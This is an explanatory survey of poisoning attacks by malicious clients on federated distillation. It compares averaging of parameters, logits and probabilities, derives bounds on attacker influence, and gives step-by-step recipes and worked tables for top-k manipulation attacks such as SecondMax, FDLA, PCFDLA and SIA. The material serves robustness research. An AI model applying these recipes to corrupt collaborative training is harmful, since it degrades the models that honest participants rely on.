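# Byzantine attacks on federated distillation: top-k manipulation, impersonation and receiver-specific predictions

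## Federated distillation and what a malicious client can do

Federated distillation lets several participants, called clients, train classifiers together without pooling their data. Each client trains a model on its own examples, runs it on a set of inputs that everyone shares, and sends out the predictions. The clients, or a server that coordinates them, then learn from the combined predictions. Hospitals that are not allowed to exchange patient records could cooperate this way, even if each runs a different kind of model. But nobody can watch a client compute its predictions, so a malicious client can send whatever it likes.

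### From parameters to predictions

Federated distillation grew out of federated learning, whose standard algorithm is federated averaging (FedAVG). A server sends all clients the same model. Each client trains it further on private data and returns the updated parameters, the millions of numbers that fix what a neural network computes. The server averages them, sends out the average, and the next round begins. Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Cronus*, write the average as

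$$\theta \leftarrow \sum_{i} \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_j |D_j|}\,\theta_i$$

where θ_i stands for the parameters from client i and |D_i| for the number of its training examples, so a client with twice the data counts twice as much. The scheme has known costs. Every client must run the same architecture, the messages grow with the model, and the parameters leak information about the private data. It also has no protection against a liar: a single malicious client can destroy the global model, since a parameter may take any value and drag the average along with it.

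Knowledge distillation moves the exchange from the inside of the model to its output. A classifier with c classes ends by computing c raw scores, the logits. The softmax function turns these scores z into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The number τ is the temperature, and a higher one flattens the probabilities. Suppose a model gives a photograph the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016; at τ = 2 they are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Either vector holds more information than the bare answer "cat", because it also shows that the picture resembles a dog more than a ship. In distillation a student model learns to reproduce such vectors from a teacher model. Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Subliminal Learning*, use the standard loss for this, the Kullback–Leibler divergence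 between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q, both at temperature τ:

$$\tau^2 \sum_{k} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The loss is zero when the two vectors agree. The factor τ² compensates for the gradients shrinking as the temperature rises. The formula does not use the true label, so it trains a student to match the teacher's predictions whether the teacher is honest or malicious.

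Papers on federated distillation use the word "logits" inconsistently. *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (Yu, Zhu and Hu, 2024) uses it for the raw scores before the softmax, whereas *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the softmax output. The difference matters for security because a server that expects probabilities can reject any vector that has negative entries or doesn't sum to 1. Raw scores have no such constraints, so a malicious client can make them as large as it wants.

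### One round, step by step

Suppose N clients share a classification task with c classes. Client i holds a private labelled dataset D_i, and everyone holds the public dataset, whose inputs are usually unlabelled. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) studies a plain version of federated distillation called FedDistill. Each round runs as follows.

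1. The server sends its current model to the clients, and each client trains it on D_i. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.
2. Client i runs its trained model on every public input x and obtains a probability vector Y_i(x) with c entries.
3. The client sends these vectors to the server. Its parameters stay at home.
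4. For each public input the server averages what it received: Ȳ(x) = (1/N) Σ_i Y_i(x).
5. The server trains its own model on the public dataset with the averages as labels, which means that it looks for the parameters w that minimise Σ_x L(h(x, w), Ȳ(x)), where h(x, w) is the model's prediction and L a loss such as cross-entropy.

In Roux and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, 20 clients go through ten such rounds with 100,000 unlabelled images from another collection as the public dataset. Each client's message then contains a million numbers, while the ResNet-18 network they train has roughly eleven million parameters. The server starts every round from a freshly initialised model. Without that restart, its accuracy stayed low. Roux and colleagues attribute this to the inaccurate predictions of the first rounds, since a network that learns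 from bad labels early on does not fully recover when the labels improve. With only honest clients, the final model classifies 87.7% of the test images correctly.

An attacker exploits the fourth step. Suppose three clients send the following predictions for one image, in the order cat, dog, ship: (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The average is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so the server trains its model to answer "cat", but with less confidence than the first two clients' predictions alone would have produced. The third client may be lying, or it may be an honest client whose private photographs show mostly dogs. The server cannot tell which from this message alone.

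That ambiguity depends on how the data are distributed across the clients. Client datasets are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when they all come from the same distribution, so each client holds roughly the same mixture of cats, dogs and ships. They are non-i.i.d. when the mixtures differ, as they do for real hospitals or phones. Uneven data reduce accuracy even when every client is honest. *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning* (Jeong et al., 2018), which introduced federated distillation, cites accuracy losses of up to 11% on handwritten digits and 51% on CIFAR-10 for ordinary federated learning. Uneven data also make an attacker harder to detect, since an unusual message may carry valuable information from an honest client's unusual dataset. Roux and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and keep to i.i.d. data, so they show a clean separation of honest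 from malicious clients only in the easier case. Tang and colleagues split their data unevenly among 50 clients.

### Who learns from the combined predictions

Protocols differ in what happens after the averaging, and the difference decides what an attacker can reach and what it gets to see.

In FedDistill the server is the student. Clients send it predictions and it sends back parameters, so a malicious client can attack only through the labels it gives the public dataset. Any manipulation that gets through does lasting harm, because the end product is the server's model, which learns only from the combined predictions. Honest clients train on true labels between rounds, but they start each time from the parameters the server has just distilled. Some hybrids also let an attacker work through the parameters. In FedDF, another method from 2020, clients upload whole models and the server distils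 from their outputs.

In a second family of methods, the clients are the students. In *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019), each party sends its class scores on the public dataset to a server, which averages them and sends the average back. Each party trains its own model to approach the average, a step known as "digest", and then returns to its private data. *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning* (Itahara et al., 2020) describes DS-FL, which similarly uses the clients' shared outputs to label an open dataset that the clients then train on. Cronus replaces the plain average with a rule that filters out suspicious predictions. Because the clients and server exchange no parameters, each client can choose its own architecture.

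For honest clients this second arrangement has an advantage. The false labels reach them as training targets on public inputs, and their own correctly labelled examples pull the other way. Chang and colleagues argue on these grounds that fine-tuning a local model on combined predictions does less damage than overwriting its parameters with a poisoned average. The attackers gain something too, because the server now hands them the combined predictions in every round. If a fraction α of the clients is malicious, and Ȳ_B is the average of what they sent, they can work out the honest average Ȳ_H from the plain average Ȳ:

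$$\bar Y_H = \frac{\bar Y - \alpha \bar Y_B}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose four of ten clients collude and all assign probability 1 to "ship", the third class, and the server returns (0.42, 0.12, 0.46). Subtracting their share leaves (0.42, 0.12, 0.06), and dividing by 0.6 gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the honest clients' average prediction. A filtering rule would make this calculation less reliable, since the attackers could no longer be sure whose predictions went into the result. Attackers can also skip the digest step to protect their own models. *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) reports accuracy for victims and attackers separately to test whether the attackers end up with better models.

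Peers can also send their predictions directly to one another, without a server. In *TallyTrain*, Achanta and Reed (2026) have each peer send only the index of its top class, which takes one byte per public input for up to 256 classes. Each peer counts the votes and distils from the resulting histogram. On CIFAR-100 with uneven data, this beat exchanging full probability vectors by a little over one percentage point, with a four-hundredth of the traffic. Achanta and Reed explain the gain by noting that an honest client's under-trained model is often confidently wrong, and a vote limits how much its confidence can count.

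Achanta and Reed also point out that a network in which every peer receives votes from every other is equivalent to one with a central relay, because all peers compute the same histogram. This holds as long as each peer sends everybody the same vote, but a malicious peer can send different votes to different peers. In *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025), clients first run an agreement protocol so that they all aggregate the same set of vectors.

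### Variants without a public dataset

A suitable public dataset is not always available. Roux and colleagues found none for CIFAR-100 that gave good accuracy, so they used the same images as private and public data. The original scheme of Jeong and colleagues does not need a public dataset. Each client averages its model's logits over all its training examples with a given label and sends one such vector per class. With c classes, the whole message is a c × c table, or 100 numbers for CIFAR-10. The server averages the tables, and when a client trains on a private dog image, it uses the "dog" row as an additional target. *SVAFD* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides methods into class-level and sample-level exchange. In class-level exchange, one false row affects every example of that class on every honest client, whereas a false prediction for one public input affects only that input.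 But the server has far fewer numbers to inspect in class-level exchange.

Fenoglio and colleagues went further in 2026 and dropped meaningful inputs altogether. Their clients start from a common model, train it on private data, and send its logits on random inputs that the server can regenerate from a shared seed. The server distils its next model from these logits. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this reached 96.83% accuracy against 97.34% for FedAVG, with clients sending 8.9 times less data. On CIFAR-10 it reached 56.3%, almost ten points below FedAVG, with 136 times less data. FedMD sent even less but reached 40.3%. The same idea works on language models, with clients sending continuations of random number sequences instead of logits. Ten participants fine-tuned a small model on school mathematics problems, and the model distilled from their number sequences solved 32.2%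 of the test problems, against 10.2% for the base model and 10.8% for a model made by averaging the participants' parameter updates.

In the main version of this method, each client draws its own random inputs, so no two clients report predictions for the same input. That would make malicious messages harder to catch, because most defences compare clients' predictions for the same input.

### Byzantine clients and the threat model

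The word "Byzantine" comes from a problem in distributed computing in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. *Power to the Clients* (2025) uses the usual definition, in which Byzantine clients are those that deviate arbitrarily from the protocol, whether they are faulty machines or attackers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) reserves the term for attacks on overall performance and treats attacks that aim to cause one chosen error as a separate kind. Under the broader definition, a Byzantine client may have either aim, and in federated distillation it may send any vector of the permitted form for any public input.

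The server can also be a threat. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all clients are honest and that the server follows the protocol but tries to copy the clients' private models from the logits. Wen and colleagues consider malicious clients and a curious server together, and also let the server lie. The attacks on accuracy described below involve an honest server and some dishonest clients.

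Attack results are hard to interpret without knowing the assumptions behind them. These assumptions differ in several ways, the first being the attacker's goal. An untargeted attacker tries to lower overall accuracy, while a targeted attacker tries to cause a particular mistake, such as making the model read stop signs with a certain sticker as speed limit signs. Work on federated distillation has focused mainly on untargeted attacks.

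Here α is the fraction of all clients that are attackers. Roux and colleagues make the standard assumption that α < 0.5 and run their main tests close to that limit, with nine Byzantine clients out of 20. Above one half, a malicious majority can behave exactly as an honest majority would, so the server has no basis for preferring the minority. Nine out of 20 is a severe test rather than a forecast of how many clients will be malicious, and Tang and colleagues use 10% to 30%. Tang and colleagues also use α for the unevenness of the data, while Yu and colleagues use it for the attacker's auxiliary information.

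The papers differ most in what they assume the attackers can see. Roux and colleagues assume that the attackers know every honest client's prediction for every public input before they send their own. Yu and colleagues assume no knowledge of the honest clients, but their attacker does know the public dataset, the server's aggregation rule, and the data and models on the devices it controls, and it prepares its attack with the help of a pre-trained classifier. An attacker who knows the previous round's average, which any client receives in FedMD, falls between these two.

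*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) criticises this strong assumption, objecting that many Byzantine attacks give the adversary full access to the honest clients' data or gradients and so presume a privacy breach before the attack begins. Roux and colleagues defend their choice by analogy with the literature on FedAVG, where attackers conventionally see the individual parameter updates. The strong attacker is the right one for testing a defence, because a defence that withstands it also withstands an attacker who knows less. Results against it are weaker evidence of what would happen in a real deployment, at least when clients communicate through a server. Peers receive one another's predictions as part of the protocol, so an attacker among them needs no breach.

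The advantage of seeing every honest client's predictions also depends on the data. Chang and colleagues assume only that the adversary holds some data from the same distribution as the honest clients' data. It can then train models honestly on that data and use their outputs to approximate the predictions the honest clients will send. This approximation should be good with i.i.d. data, so most of the advantage should disappear, but it gets worse with non-i.i.d. data, where seeing the real predictions matters more.

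Colluding attackers coordinate, for example by all promoting the same false class for the same input. Chang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues assume collusion, because a single adversary controls all the malicious clients. The attack by Tang and colleagues does not need it, because each malicious client rearranges its own outputs by a fixed rule.

Roux and colleagues assume that the server knows which client sent which predictions and that attackers cannot change their names between rounds. Any defence that tracks clients' past behaviour depends on this. If clients can register freely, one machine may pose as many, which the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists separately as a Sybil attack. A single intruder who adds nine false identities to ten honest clients controls 9 of 19 votes, or 47%. The limit on α therefore partly depends on who checks admissions.

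Finally, attacks differ in whether a malicious client sends the same message to every receiver or a separate one to each. This choice exists only in peer-to-peer networks, because a server is the only receiver when there is one. *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (2023) argues that, for peers that share parameters, the added powers of malicious participants always make peer-to-peer learning less robust than learning with a server.

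| | Roux and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Server trains on the average | Server returns combined predictions | Server returns combined logits | Server returns averaged outputs; no public dataset |
| Goal | Disrupt training | Lower accuracy overall | Lower accuracy overall | Lower accuracy through plausible wrong classes |
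| Fraction of attackers | Below 0.5; 0.45 in the main tests | Just under the limit each aggregation rule claims to tolerate | At most 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| What attackers see | Every honest prediction, before they send | Data from the same distribution as honest clients' data | Public data, aggregation rule, their own devices | Their own outputs |
| Collusion | Yes | Yes, one adversary | Yes, one adversary | Unnecessary |
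| Identity | Fixed | Open | Open | Open |
| Messages per round | One, to the server | One, to the server | One, to the server | One, to the server |

The four papers' settings differ too much for a direct comparison of the accuracy losses they report. Roux and colleagues, for example, measure the drop with nine informed attackers out of 20 and i.i.d. data, while Tang and colleagues measure it with five attackers out of 50 who know only their own outputs. The bottom row of the table is the same for all four papers, so none of their threat models covers the peer-to-peer case.

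## How much a corrupted prediction can change the average

FedAVG and FedDistill both average the clients' messages, but they allow different values in those messages. As a result, a single malicious client can dictate the average in FedAVG but can barely change it in FedDistill.

### Why one client controls the FedAVG average

Suppose N clients count equally and client j wants the averaged parameters to equal some vector w̃ of its own choosing. It sends

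$$w_j = N\tilde w - \sum_{i \neq j} w_i$$

If the attacker sends the number of clients times w̃, minus the sum of the other clients' parameters, the average is exactly w̃. For example, if 19 of 20 clients send 0.5 for a single parameter, an attacker that wants an average of −3 sends 20 × (−3) − 9.5 = −69.5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that this works for any weighted sum in which the attacker's weight isn't zero, so weighting clients by the size of their datasets gives no protection. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but it would first have to identify the attacker. The attacker must see the other clients' parameters before sending its own to hit w̃ exactly, but it can ruin the model without seeing them by sending very large numbers.

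The same formula fails for probabilities. If 19 honest clients average (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and ship, an attacker that wants the overall average to be (0, 0, 1) would have to send (−13.3, −3.8, 18.1). These entries sum to 1, but the negative ones expose the attacker. Within the probability simplex, the set of valid probability vectors, one client out of N can shift each entry of the average by at most 1/N. This attacker can raise "ship" the most by sending (0, 0, 1), which changes the average to (0.665, 0.19, 0.145).

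### What the attackers' share does to training

With several attackers, Roux and colleagues split the average for each public input into an honest and a Byzantine part:

$$\bar Y = (1-\alpha)\,\bar Y_H + \alpha\,\bar Y_B$$

The attackers choose only their own mean prediction Ȳ_B, so they shift the average away from the honest mean Ȳ_H by α(Ȳ_B − Ȳ_H). Two probability vectors are at most √2 apart in Euclidean distance, so the shift is at most √2·α. It is that large only when every honest client assigns probability 1 to one class and every attacker assigns probability 1 to another.

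The server then trains on the displaced average, so the next step is to see how the displacement changes the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step. For a softmax classifier trained with cross-entropy, the gradient on one public input x is

$$\nabla_w \mathcal L = J(x,w)^{\top}\big(h(x,w) - \bar Y(x)\big)$$

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the model's raw scores with respect to its parameters. The label Ȳ enters this expression linearly, so an error in the label produces a proportional error in the gradient:

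$$\big\|\nabla_w \mathcal L(w,\bar Y_H) - \nabla_w \mathcal L(w,\bar Y)\big\| \le C\alpha\,\big\|\bar Y_H - \bar Y_B\big\| \le \sqrt2\,C\alpha$$

The constant C bounds the size of J, which measures how sensitive the model's scores are to small changes in the parameters. C depends on the public inputs and the current parameters but not on the clients' predictions, so attackers can't enlarge it by sending a more extreme vector.

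From this bound Roux and colleagues derive a result about where training ends. Suppose the server trains until the gradient of its corrupted objective is zero. At that point the gradient of the honest objective, the one with Ȳ_H as labels, is at most √2·C·α. For gradient descent that stops earlier, they show that the squared honest gradient, averaged over T steps, is at most

$$\frac{2L\,F(w_0)}{T} + 2\alpha^2C^2$$

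where F(w₀) is the honest loss at the start and L limits how quickly the honest gradient can change. Longer training shrinks the left-hand term but leaves 2α²C², the attackers' contribution, in place. With no attackers that contribution is zero, and training converges to a solution of the honest objective.

Roux and colleagues describe this as convergence to the neighbourhood of an honest solution. They prove something a little weaker, that the honest gradient is small where training ends, which doesn't guarantee high accuracy. They also give no numerical value for C, so the bound at α = 0.45, which is 0.64·C, could be large or small. Their proof does show that the harm grows in proportion to α and cannot grow without limit, as it can in FedAVG.

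### When the top class changes

A classifier's accuracy depends on which class comes first, so it is useful to know when attackers can change the top class of a label. Let t be the top class of the honest average, and let every attacker put probability 1 on a false class k. After averaging, t has probability (1−α)Ȳ_H,t and k has (1−α)Ȳ_H,k + α. Class k wins when

$$\bar Y_{H,t} - \bar Y_{H,k} < \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

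The left side is the honest margin over k. Every class other than k shrinks by the factor 1−α, so none of them can overtake t, and k becomes the new top class. The attackers cannot do better by spreading their probability, because any probability they give to another class is taken from k.

| Malicious clients out of 20 | α | They can promote class k if the honest margin over it is below |
|---|---|---|
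| 1 | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.429 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.818 |

With nine malicious clients and an honest average of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), cat leads ship by 0.6, which is below the threshold of 0.818. If every attacker predicts ship with probability 1, the average becomes (0.385, 0.11, 0.505) and ship overtakes cat. If the honest average is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the margin is 0.85 and cat stays ahead, but the same attack changes the average to (0.495, 0.0275, 0.4775). The server trains on the whole vector, so it still learns that the picture is about as likely to show a ship as a cat.

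The attackers' effect on the average depends heavily on collusion. If five of the nine attackers vote for ship and four for dog, the average in the first example is (0.385, 0.31, 0.305) and cat remains the top class.

### The first comparison with FedAVG

Roux and colleagues tested FedAVG and FedDistill with a ResNet-18 network on CINIC-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the fraction of Byzantine clients. Against FedAVG, the attackers sent Gaussian noise in place of their trained parameters, and the model collapsed with two attackers out of 20. Against FedDistill, all attackers agreed on one randomly chosen class for each public image and assigned it probability 1. With nine attackers out of 20, the final accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 80.2% when all clients were honest. On CIFAR-10, the same attack reduced accuracy from 87.7% to 84.6%.

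This result can be consistent with the threshold of 0.818. Nine colluding attackers probably do overturn the labels of a great many images, but the random class has nothing to do with what an image shows, so the false labels contain no pattern that a network could learn. Suppose the honest clients predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for a large group of similar cat pictures, and the attackers pick cat, dog or ship at random for each one. About two thirds of these pictures end up with the wrong top class. The average label over the group is still (0.535, 0.26, 0.205), and a network that cannot predict which picture got which random class will learn something close to that average. Roux and colleagues also end training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving, which should keep the server from memorising the individual errors.

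Other research also finds that training can tolerate many random labels. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports more than 90% accuracy for networks trained on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled examples added for each correctly labelled one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, given enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the probability of a random wrong label stays below (K−1)/K for K classes, which is 0.9 for ten classes. Nine attackers out of 20 contribute 0.45 of each label, so theory predicts that FedDistill should withstand them.

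The two attacks are therefore not equally strong tests. Gaussian noise is crude, but it enters an unbounded average, where even one client can do any amount of damage. Random labels use little of the influence that FedDistill leaves to an attacker. When Roux and colleagues gave the same nine clients a loss-maximising attack, which deliberately picks the false class for each image, accuracy on CINIC-10 fell by 25.6 points to 54.6%, compared with a fall of 3.3 points under random labels. FedDistill is still more robust than plain FedAVG, because a single attacker can reduce FedAVG to guessing and nine do not do that to FedDistill. But the nearly flat curve in the first experiment shows only FedDistill's resistance to random labels.

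### Where the protection weakens

The argument so far assumes that the server averages probabilities. If it averages raw logits, the takeover formula applies again, because a logit may take any value. Suppose 19 clients send the logits (4, 2, 0) and one attacker sends (−200, 0, 200). The averaged logits are (−6.2, 1.9, 10), and the softmax gives ship a probability above 0.999. If the server instead applies the softmax to each client's logits before averaging, the attacker's message becomes (0, 0, 1) and the average is (0.824, 0.111, 0.065). Achanta and Reed count the original federated distillation scheme and FedMD among the methods that exchange logits.

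*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies servers that combine clients' predictions when the models are used, but, unlike in federated distillation, nothing is trained on the result. The paper tests COPUR, a defence that tries to reconstruct the uncorrupted logits before combining them, against attackers that flip and amplify their logits. With one attacker among 17 clients, raising the amplification from 1 to 16 reduced COPUR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost to chance. The paper's own method, which works on probabilities, remained stable. Other attacks shuffle the entries of logit vectors (Yu and colleagues) or manipulate their confidence levels (*Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*).

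Even with probabilities, a few attackers can change the label of an input with a low margin. If the honest average is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the top class leads dog by 0.1, and two attackers out of 20 can turn the label into "dog". Dhasade and colleagues give the example of (½, ½−ε, ε) and (½−ε, ½, ε), which have different top classes but become arbitrarily close as ε shrinks. No limit on how far the average moves, including the √2·α above, can therefore guarantee the top class by itself. For one robust replacement of the average, Dhasade and colleagues prove a bound on the risk of a changed answer that depends on the fraction of corrupted clients, how much the clients' predictions disagree, and the margin. Low margins should be common in the first rounds, when the honest models are still poor, and with non-i.i.d. data, because clients that have seen different classes disagree. They should also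 be more common with 100 classes than with ten.

Errors may also build up from round to round. The bound on the gradient compares the corrupted average with the honest average of the same round. But the honest clients start each round from the distilled model, so a successful attack makes their next predictions worse and shifts Ȳ_H away from its value without attackers. Local training counteracts this shift. If it undid half of the inherited damage in each round, while the attackers added the same amount again, the total would level off at twice the damage of a single round. If it undid none, the damage would grow with every round. Roux and colleagues' proof doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, since it treats each round separately. Their random-label experiment ended with a loss of about three points after ten rounds, so the errors did not grow out of control there. Errors can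 build up even if the server's model is restarted in every round, because the clients can still pass old errors on.

### Distillation added to parameter sharing

One finding seems to contradict the idea that distillation makes federated learning more robust. Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024), in *HYDRA-FL*, report that it can amplify attacks. They study methods in which clients send parameters, as in FedAVG, and use distillation only as an extra term in their local training:

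$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal L_{KD}$$

The cross-entropy term L_CE fits the client's model to its own labels. The distillation term L_KD, weighted by β, pulls the client's model towards the global model. This keeps the clients' models from drifting apart when their data is uneven, but it also pulls honest clients' models towards a global model that attackers have poisoned.

Khan and colleagues let 20% of the clients manipulate their parameters and gave the attackers access to the honest clients' data. As a defence, the server used a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for FedAVG, FedNTD and HYDRA-FL. FedNTD distils the global model's scores for all classes except the true one, and HYDRA-FL is the remedy that Khan and colleagues propose.

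| Data | FedAVG, no attack | FedAVG, attack | FedNTD, no attack | FedNTD, attack | HYDRA-FL, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.12 | 74.48 | 93.03 | 58.09 | 76.67 |
| CIFAR-10, most uneven split | 44.69 | 31.27 | 46.94 | 21.72 | 25.15 |
| CIFAR-10, least uneven split | 70.57 | 48.27 | 71.79 | 52.51 | 52.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.17 | 12.92 | 29.10 | 13.92 | 14.33 |

On MNIST and the most uneven version of CIFAR-10, distillation helped when there was no attack but hurt under attack. In the other two rows, FedNTD did better than FedAVG even under attack. Khan and colleagues argue that the effect is inherent in any method that aligns clients with the global model, but they assume in their formal argument that the loss rises with β whenever there is an attacker, and these two rows are evidence against such a general claim. In their tests, MOON, which aligns the models' internal representations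 instead of their predictions, amplified the attack on every dataset, though often by only a point or two.

The attacks in *HYDRA-FL* don't contradict the bound for FedDistill, because the attackers send parameters, not predictions. The average of the parameters is unbounded, so attackers can corrupt the global model through it, and distillation then spreads the damage to honest clients. FedDistill is protected because it limits what attackers can send, and adding a distillation step to FedAVG doesn't impose that limit.

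HYDRA-FL instead reduces how much clients learn from the poisoned model. Clients give less weight to the distillation term at the output layer and add a second term at an early layer, using a small auxiliary classifier. Early layers are expected to learn basic features that an attack distorts less. The method recovered most of the lost accuracy on MNIST. On the most uneven CIFAR-10 split, reducing the output-layer weight to a quarter raised accuracy under attack from 25.15% to 28.81%, below the 31.27% that FedAVG reached without distillation.

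## Attacks that rewrite the highest-scoring classes

Colluding attackers can change the top class of an averaged prediction when the honest margin is small enough. In the simplest approach, each malicious client runs its model as the protocol requires, edits the highest scores and sends the edited vector. "Top-k manipulation" is a collective name for attacks that reorder or rescale the k highest-scoring classes, published under names such as SecondMax, FDLA and logit flipping. Several of them also alter the lower scores, but the resulting label usually depends on the changes to the top two classes.

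### Why the runner-up is the cheapest target

Suppose the honest clients' predictions average (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and ship, and 35% of all clients are malicious. If every attacker assigns probability 1 to dog, the average over all clients is 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455 for cat and 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.48 for dog, so the label becomes "dog". If they all choose ship, it gets only 0.065 + 0.35 = 0.415, and cat stays ahead with 0.455.

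By the margin condition, m < α/(1−α), where m is the honest margin over the promoted class, the attackers' share α must exceed m/(1+m). Dog trails cat by 0.5, so promoting it takes more than a third of the clients, or seven out of 20. Ship trails by 0.6, so promoting it takes more than 37.5%, or eight out of 20. The attacker counts differ much more when two classes are nearly tied in the honest average. If that average is (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), one attacker out of 20 can promote the second class, while promoting the third takes seven.

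No false class needs fewer attackers than the runner-up, which by definition trails the top class by the smallest margin. Unlike random labels, the false labels from this choice also follow a rule that a network can learn, such as labelling cats that look like dogs as "dogs". But a different false class might do more harm to the trained model, even if it needs more attackers.

The attackers also have to know which class ranks second in the honest average. If they have to guess it from their own models, their votes may split between classes.

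### Seven rules applied to one prediction

Suppose a malicious client's model gives a cat photo the logits in the first row of the table below. The softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.586 for cat, 0.216 for dog and 0.079 for frog, with the rest spread over the other seven classes.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FedTKD*, used two simple attacks to test a defence. The first, which they call label flipping, is a random swap:

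1. Find the highest score.
2. Exchange it with the score of a randomly chosen class.

Their attackers did this to half of the samples. The second attack, SecondMax, leaves the top class in place and raises its competitors:

1. Find the highest score, M.
2. Pick several other classes at random (five of the other nine in the paper's ten-class example).
3. Set their scores slightly below M.

Tang and colleagues proposed FDLA, the Federated Distillation Logits Attack, which shifts the whole ranking by one place:

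1. Rank the classes by score.
2. Give the top class the lowest score.
3. Give every other class the score of the class directly above it.

The same team's successor, PCFDLA (the PC stands for "peak-controlled"), replaces the scores altogether:

1. Rank the classes by score.
2. Give the runner-up a preset value S.
3. Give every other class, including the top one, the value −S.

One sentence in *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* assigns S to the highest-scoring class, but the paper's formula and numbered steps assign it to the second-highest.

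Yu and colleagues prepare their attack in advance by building one shuffle table for each class:

1. Train a classifier on the public data and average its logits over all examples of a class.
2. Sort the averaged scores into high, middle and low groups with k-means, a method that puts nearby numbers together.
3. Swap randomly chosen scores between groups 500 times, keeping only the swaps that mix the groups more thoroughly.
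4. Adjust the result so that the highest score lands on the class that had the lowest.
5. During training, rearrange the client's logits by this table and multiply them by a factor η greater than 1.

The last two attacks come from Dhasade and colleagues, who study servers that combine predictions when the models are used. Logit flipping, which they take from earlier work, multiplies a client's own output by a negative number. Their new attack, SIA (Strongest Inverted Attack), votes for the runner-up:

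1. Find the most probable class other than the correct one.
2. Send probability 1 for that class and 0 for all others.

In the black-box version, each attacker finds this class from its own prediction, while in the white-box version all attackers find it from the aggregate the server would compute without the attack. Both versions assume that the attacker knows the correct label. On unlabelled public data, the attacker would have to use its model's highest-scoring class instead.

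The table shows all seven rules applied to the cat photograph. For illustration, the random swap exchanges cat with ship, SecondMax raises five classes to 3.9, S is 4, and both η and the flipping factor are 2. The shuffle shown is one of many possible shuffles.

| Message | cat | dog | frog | deer | bird | horse | plane | ship | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest logits | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
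| Random swap | −0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | −1 | −1.5 |
| SecondMax | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1 | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | −1.5 |
| FDLA | −1.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| PCFDLA | −4 | 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Shuffle and scale | −2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 6 | 4 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Logit flipping | −8 | −6 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SIA (probabilities) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

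PCFDLA and SIA are closely related. To attack a defence that works on logits, Dhasade and colleagues modified SIA to give the second-highest-scoring class a multiple of the vector's largest logit and every other class the negative of that multiple. This is the PCFDLA rule with S adapted to each input.

### Why it matters whether the server averages logits or probabilities

Suppose three of ten clients send one of these messages and the other seven send the honest vector. The next table shows the averaged scores of cat and dog and the highest-scoring class. For SIA, the logit columns use the rewritten version with a multiple of 2.

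| Attack | Logits: cat | Logits: dog | Top class | Probabilities: cat | Probabilities: dog | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.00 | cat | 0.586 | 0.216 | cat |
| Random swap | 2.65 | 3.00 | dog | 0.412 | 0.216 | cat |
| SecondMax | 4.00 | 3.00 | cat | 0.461 | 0.169 | cat |
| FDLA | 2.35 | 3.30 | dog | 0.411 | 0.327 | cat |
| PCFDLA | 1.60 | 3.30 | dog | 0.411 | 0.450 | dog |
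| Shuffle and scale | 2.20 | 3.00 | dog | 0.410 | 0.153 | cat |
| Logit flipping | 0.40 | 0.30 | cat | 0.410 | 0.151 | cat |
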